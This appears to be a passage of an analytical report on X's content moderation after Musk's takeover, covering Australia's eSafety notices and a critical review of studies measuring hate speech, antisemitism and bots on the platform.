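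According to eSafety's summary of the case, the tribunal found that the Commissioner can ask questions but must frame them by reference to the basic expectations. The tribunal therefore rejected X's broadest argument but limited how she can word a notice. The summary does not say whether X then had to answer this notice.

The tribunal case kept X's answers out of the set eSafety published in March 2025, at least for a time. The other companies' answers showed that Messenger, WhatsApp and Telegram did nothing to detect livestreamed terrorism, although a gunman had broadcast the 2019 Christchurch attack on Facebook. YouTube used hash matching only to find exact copies of known terrorist material, a serious limitation given that Meta had found more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video within days. Threads took 2.5 days on average to respond to user reports, and Reddit took 1.3 days.

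Comparable answers from X would have been especially useful because the report covered April 2023 to February 2024, when X was losing moderators quickly. They could have shown whether its software caught altered copies of terrorist videos, whether it monitored live broadcasts for attacks, and how long people waited for a reply. X later described its "hybrid system" without addressing any of these points.

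Telegram also missed its deadline, by more than five months, and received an infringement notice for A$957,780. But it eventually provided information, which eSafety included in the report.

X continues to resist some of Australia's demands. In July 2026 it accused the government of seeking unfair information-gathering powers for the regulator as part of tougher enforcement of the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk's X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). It won a separate case in August 2026, when Justice Raper (2026) ruled that an industry standard written for other kinds of online service did not apply to X. A new law has since raised penalties for ignoring notices to remove material, as Telecompaper reported in *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, but these notices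 don't require platforms to answer questions.

### Can compelled answers be trusted?

X's first answers were unreliable despite the threat of a penalty. Both notices that it answered produced 14 deficient responses, and for the online hate notice, the Commissioner did not publicly say which ones. Readers of her summary can't tell whether the response times, for example, were right the first time or were corrected later.

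X's unfavourable answers could also be wrong, even though a company has little reason to invent slower response times or missing tools. The livestreaming answer was a denial too, and whoever wrote it overlooked a feature that X offered and tools that it used. The same could have happened when X said it had no tool for detecting pile-ons.

X had chances to correct such mistakes. It commented on drafts of both summaries and considered seeking an injunction over the one on hate. It would have had good reason to object to an error that made its systems look worse than they were. But X had also commented on the first summary for months without correcting the livestreaming answer.

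The regulator could catch that error because any user can see live video. To check a median response time or the number of violations found in private messages, it would need to know how X calculated the figure and see a sample of the underlying records.

In July 2025 eSafety also corrected its own announcement about terrorist material, which had wrongly described how Google used hash matching on its Drive service and what 258 user reports about its Gemini model covered.

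Even so, Australia's notices have an advantage over X's reports under the DSA, because a regulator reads the answers, notices what is missing and asks again. X decides for itself how to fill in its EU reports, and its entries in the DSA Transparency Database contradict those reports.

X gave the Commissioner a moderator count close to the one in its first EU report, which makes both counts more believable. But no second source exists for the response times or the share of reports upheld.

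## Did harmful content increase, and can the shift to automation explain it?

Researchers who compared Twitter before and after the sale found more hateful posts afterwards, at least in English and until mid-2023. The cuts to moderators are a poor explanation for that increase, because Twitter had cut only 13% of its moderators by May 2023 and X made most of its cuts after November 2023, when the data in these studies had already ended.

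### How much did hateful posts increase?

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) is a count of antisemitic tweets made for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the company CASM Technology. *X-posing Free Speech* (Arun, Chhatani and colleagues, 2024) compares the month before the sale with the month after.

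| Study | What it counted | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickey and colleagues | Posts with slurs, per week | 2,179 | 3,246 | +50% |
| Miller and colleagues | Antisemitic tweets, per week | 6,204 | 12,762 | +106% |
| Arun and colleagues | Tweets with ethnic slurs, per day | 15,337 | 16,658 | +9% |

The first study, by Hickey and colleagues, is the most reliable. They took posts from short, random periods of each day and kept those containing slurs common in hate groups on Reddit. They then discarded milder posts using Perspective, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of text. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were harmful, compared with 44 out of 100 before filtering.

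To gauge overall activity, the study also counted posts containing ordinary words such as "thing" and "tell", which rose by 8%. Relative to that baseline, hateful posts increased by about 38%. Racist posts rose by 42% and homophobic ones by about a third, while transphobic posts more than tripled, from 115 to 418 a week.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), had a more dramatic result, with hateful users' rate of hate speech quadrupling immediately after the sale. But the researchers chose these 195 users because each had posted a hateful tweet in October or November 2022, and this method can exaggerate a real increase. For example, someone who posted a single slur on 28 October would enter the sample because of that tweet, and then show a jump on that day.

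Arun and colleagues write that tweets containing the 32 slurs they studied rose by 33%, but their daily averages rose by only 9%. Multiplying those averages by the number of days gives almost exactly the million tweets they collected, so both figures seem to describe the same tweets. The 33% may be an average of the increases for each slur, which would give a rare slur as much weight as a common one.

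Slurs also appear in only a small part of the hate speech on X. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which had native speakers label a sample of tweets from 21 September 2022, estimates that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in eight languages. The 2025 study counted about 2,200 hateful tweets with slurs a week in English. Hate that avoids well-known slurs may have risen more, less or not at all.

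### Could the researchers' software have created the increase?

The ISD figure is the most vulnerable to this problem. ISD's researchers collected over a million tweets containing any of 119 words and phrases related to antisemitism, then combined 22 classifiers to pick out the antisemitic ones. Miller (2023) estimated in *Antisemitic speech on Twitter surged 105% after Elon Musk took over* that the system was right about 75% of the time.

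That measures accuracy, and precision could be much lower. The system flagged 325,739 tweets, at most a third of those collected. If it classified 75% of antisemitic tweets and 75% of harmless ones correctly, no more than about 35% of its flags were correct. Miller did not give separate error rates for the two groups, so the real share may be higher.

Errors this common can make a surge of discussion about antisemitism look like a surge of antisemitism. If the software wrongly flags a quarter of harmless tweets, 10,000 extra tweets condemning an antisemitic remark will add 2,500 to the count of antisemitic tweets.

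In *Conversations About Jews on Twitter*, Jikeli and Soemer counted an average of 23,508 tweets a day containing the word "Jews" from January to September 2022, and 55,862 a day from 1 October to 6 November 2022. Much of the increase came from reactions to remarks by the rapper Ye (formerly Kanye West) and Donald Trump, and it began weeks before the sale of Twitter. In a random sample of 100 tweets from 30 October, more than half called out antisemitism. Counting slurs would not have reliably measured antisemitism either. On the day when one slur against Jews peaked, 1,034 of the 1,047 tweets containing it were retweets of a woman complaining about another user's name.

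Jikeli and Soemer judged 18% of their sample antisemitic, compared with 8.6% of tweets of the same kind in 2021. But they had picked a peak day, and Jikeli (2023) put the share at 6% to 20%, depending on the period, in *Proof That Antisemitism Is Up on Twitter and Other Social Media Platforms*, so 18% may not have been unusual for a peak. Even so, if the share stays the same while the conversation doubles, users see twice as many antisemitic tweets. The increase was probably real, but smaller than 106% and partly due to events outside Twitter.

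The timing of the data collection may also have inflated the ISD figure. ISD began collecting tweets in early December 2022, so it missed those that had already disappeared, and older tweets had more time to disappear. About 20% of the hateful tweets from 21 September were gone five months later. If ISD missed 20% of the tweets from before the sale and none from after it, the true increase was about 65%.

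The 2025 study is less exposed to both problems. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets, so missing tweets should have affected the study's hateful and ordinary posts almost equally. Even if all the harmless posts it wrongly counted as hateful came from after the sale, an error rate of 9% would still leave an increase of about a quarter.

Newer language models have not removed the problem. *A Home for Hate* reports 679,584 posts that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled antisemitic, with an F1 score of 0.85. This score combines precision and recall, and is compatible with a precision anywhere from 74% to 100%, so as few as about 500,000 of those posts may actually be antisemitic.

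### Did fewer people see the hateful posts?

Musk responded to these counts by arguing that views matter more than posts. On 23 November 2022 he claimed that views of hate speech had spiked briefly and then fallen below their level before the sale. On 2 December he tweeted that hate speech impressions, the number of times users viewed such tweets, "continue to decline, despite significant user growth".

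Musk is right that views are the better measure of harm to readers, since a slur does less damage when fewer people see it. But as Hickey and colleagues pointed out, he did not reveal how Twitter had identified hate speech for the November claim. The definition could change the result, because X's differs from that of most researchers. X treats "cisgender", a standard term for people who are not transgender, as a slur.

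Outside researchers had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes as a substitute for views. In the 2025 study, hateful posts received 70% more likes per week after the sale. Likes per post rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of hateful posts. In the ISD data, likes per antisemitic tweet fell from 6.4 to 6, but the number of these tweets doubled, so total likes rose by about 93%.

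If Twitter had sharply reduced the reach of hateful tweets, likes per tweet should have fallen much more than they did. But likes are an imperfect guide to views. Their rank correlation in the 2023 data was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Likes could also rise while views fall if sympathetic readers replace critical ones.

These figures are also a poor test of X's current policy. Twitter announced restricted-reach labels in April 2023, after the ISD data ended and less than two months before the 2025 study's data ended. X could test Musk's claim by publishing monthly views of hateful posts from before and after the sale, along with its definition of hateful and a sample of posts for outsiders to check.

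### Did the software keep out more bots?

Counts of fake accounts are a more direct test of automation than counts of hateful posts, because software already handled nearly all spam enforcement before the sale.

Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same posts or were active at the same times. The number of posts by these coordinated accounts did not change significantly after the sale. Accounts picked at random looked somewhat more automated afterwards, but the researchers compared only 100 from each period. When they gave more weight to active accounts, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks had been declining before the sale but increased after it.

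One of the three methods wrongly classed the National Basketball Association's official account as part of a coordinated network, and all three probably miss many fake accounts. Still, the results give no sign that Musk was fulfilling his promise to defeat spam bots, and they also don't show that X's defences collapsed after it lost 80% of its safety engineers.

### What else changed at the same time?

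A comparison of Twitter before and after October 2022 measures the combined effect of everything that changed inside and outside the company. Several of those changes could have increased hate even if Twitter had kept dividing moderation work between software and people in the same way.

| Change | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| Looser rules | More of the kinds of post that the new rules allow |
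| Restored accounts | An increase concentrated among users Twitter had banned |
| Paid verification | More reach for subscribers' hateful posts than for similar posts by other users |
| New ranking | A change in views per hateful post, even if the number of posts stays the same |
| End of cheap data access | Smaller and less reliable samples, with no change in hate itself |
| Fewer moderators | Posts that need human judgement stay up longer, especially in languages that lost moderators |

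Transphobic posts show how hard it is to separate these causes. In April 2023, Twitter deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. That month, a Bud Light beer advertisement featuring a transgender influencer set off a boycott and a wave of abuse. The researchers left out the peak week, but the effects of the boycott and the new rules may have overlapped in other weeks.

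The increase also began just before the sale, so changes made by Musk's management can't explain how it started. Some users may have expected looser moderation and started posting harmful content early. Others joined when he took over. ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) reports that between 27 October and 6 November, people created 3,855 accounts that posted antisemitic tweets, more than triple the earlier rate. However, these were less than 3% of the accounts in the study that posted such tweets. Miller thought changes to moderation were "only partly to blame".

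#### How much hate could moderators have been holding back?

Twitter was removing little hate even before the cuts. Of every 100 hateful tweets from September 2022, about 80 were still online five months later. If nobody had removed any, all 100 would have stayed up, an increase of about 25%. The 2025 study measured an increase of 50%, or 38% relative to overall activity. Even a complete end to removals could not explain an increase that large, so people must also have been posting more hate.

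This estimate has limits. The researchers collected the tweets ten minutes after publication, so they missed any that software had already removed. This matters less for human review, since Twitter took a median of ten hours to respond to reports of hateful tweets. Moderation also has indirect effects, because suspended users cannot post again and others may hold back for fear of suspension. If users believed nobody was enforcing the rules, they could have posted more hate even while moderators worked as before.

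ISD's data on removals don't suggest a collapse in enforcement either. About 12% of the antisemitic tweets from after the sale later became unavailable, compared with 6% of those from before. Twitter may have been removing more, but ISD probably missed many older tweets that had disappeared before it started collecting, and users may have deleted some of the tweets themselves.

Replacing reviewers with software would probably still leave more hate online. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested publicly available classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on its labelled tweets, and none combined high precision with high recall. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. X's own models may do better because they can use signals that outsiders lack, such as an account's behaviour. These tests measured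 how well software identifies hate, so they don't show that automation caused the increase on Twitter.

### Which comparison could isolate the effect of fewer reviewers?

Comparing languages, which could test X's software, would also work for hateful posts. Suppose the share of hateful posts still online after a week rises from 60% to 75% in Portuguese, which lost moderators, and from 60% to 65% in French, which gained some. If everything else affected both languages equally, the extra ten percentage points are the effect of losing moderators. Measuring how long posts stay up works better than counting them, because a scandal in Brazil could increase the number of hateful posts in Portuguese without any change in moderation.

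No published study appears to have compared languages before and after the cuts. The nearest evidence comes from *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), which found that banned adult advertisements were more likely to get past moderation if they were not in English. The 2025 study covers only English, the language of about 31% of posts.

*X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) compares posts in which people disclosed mental health problems with a control group of other Twitter posts. After the sale, words such as "I" and "me" became about 11% more common in the disclosures and 7% less common in the control group. This design can separate a change in how people disclose problems from a general change in language on Twitter. But a similar study of hate could not isolate the effect of losing moderators, because the same company moderated both groups and the cuts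 would have affected the control group too.

Choosing which languages to compare would also be difficult. There were already too few Spanish and Portuguese moderators to reduce users' exposure to hate by much, so losing some of them would change little. A comparison of Portuguese with French could therefore find no effect even if human review works well where a platform has enough staff.

X could get a clearer answer from its own records. If it acts automatically on posts that score above a threshold and sends those just below it to moderators, it could compare posts just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, a post that scores 0.91 should be much like one that scores 0.89, so a large difference in errors or in views before removal would probably be due to whether the automated system or a moderator made the decision.

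Better still, X could run an experiment that randomly assigns flagged posts, except threats and child abuse material, to either software alone or a moderator. A separate panel could judge both groups of posts without knowing whether software or a moderator had decided each case. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, so looser rules, restored accounts and outside events would affect them equally.
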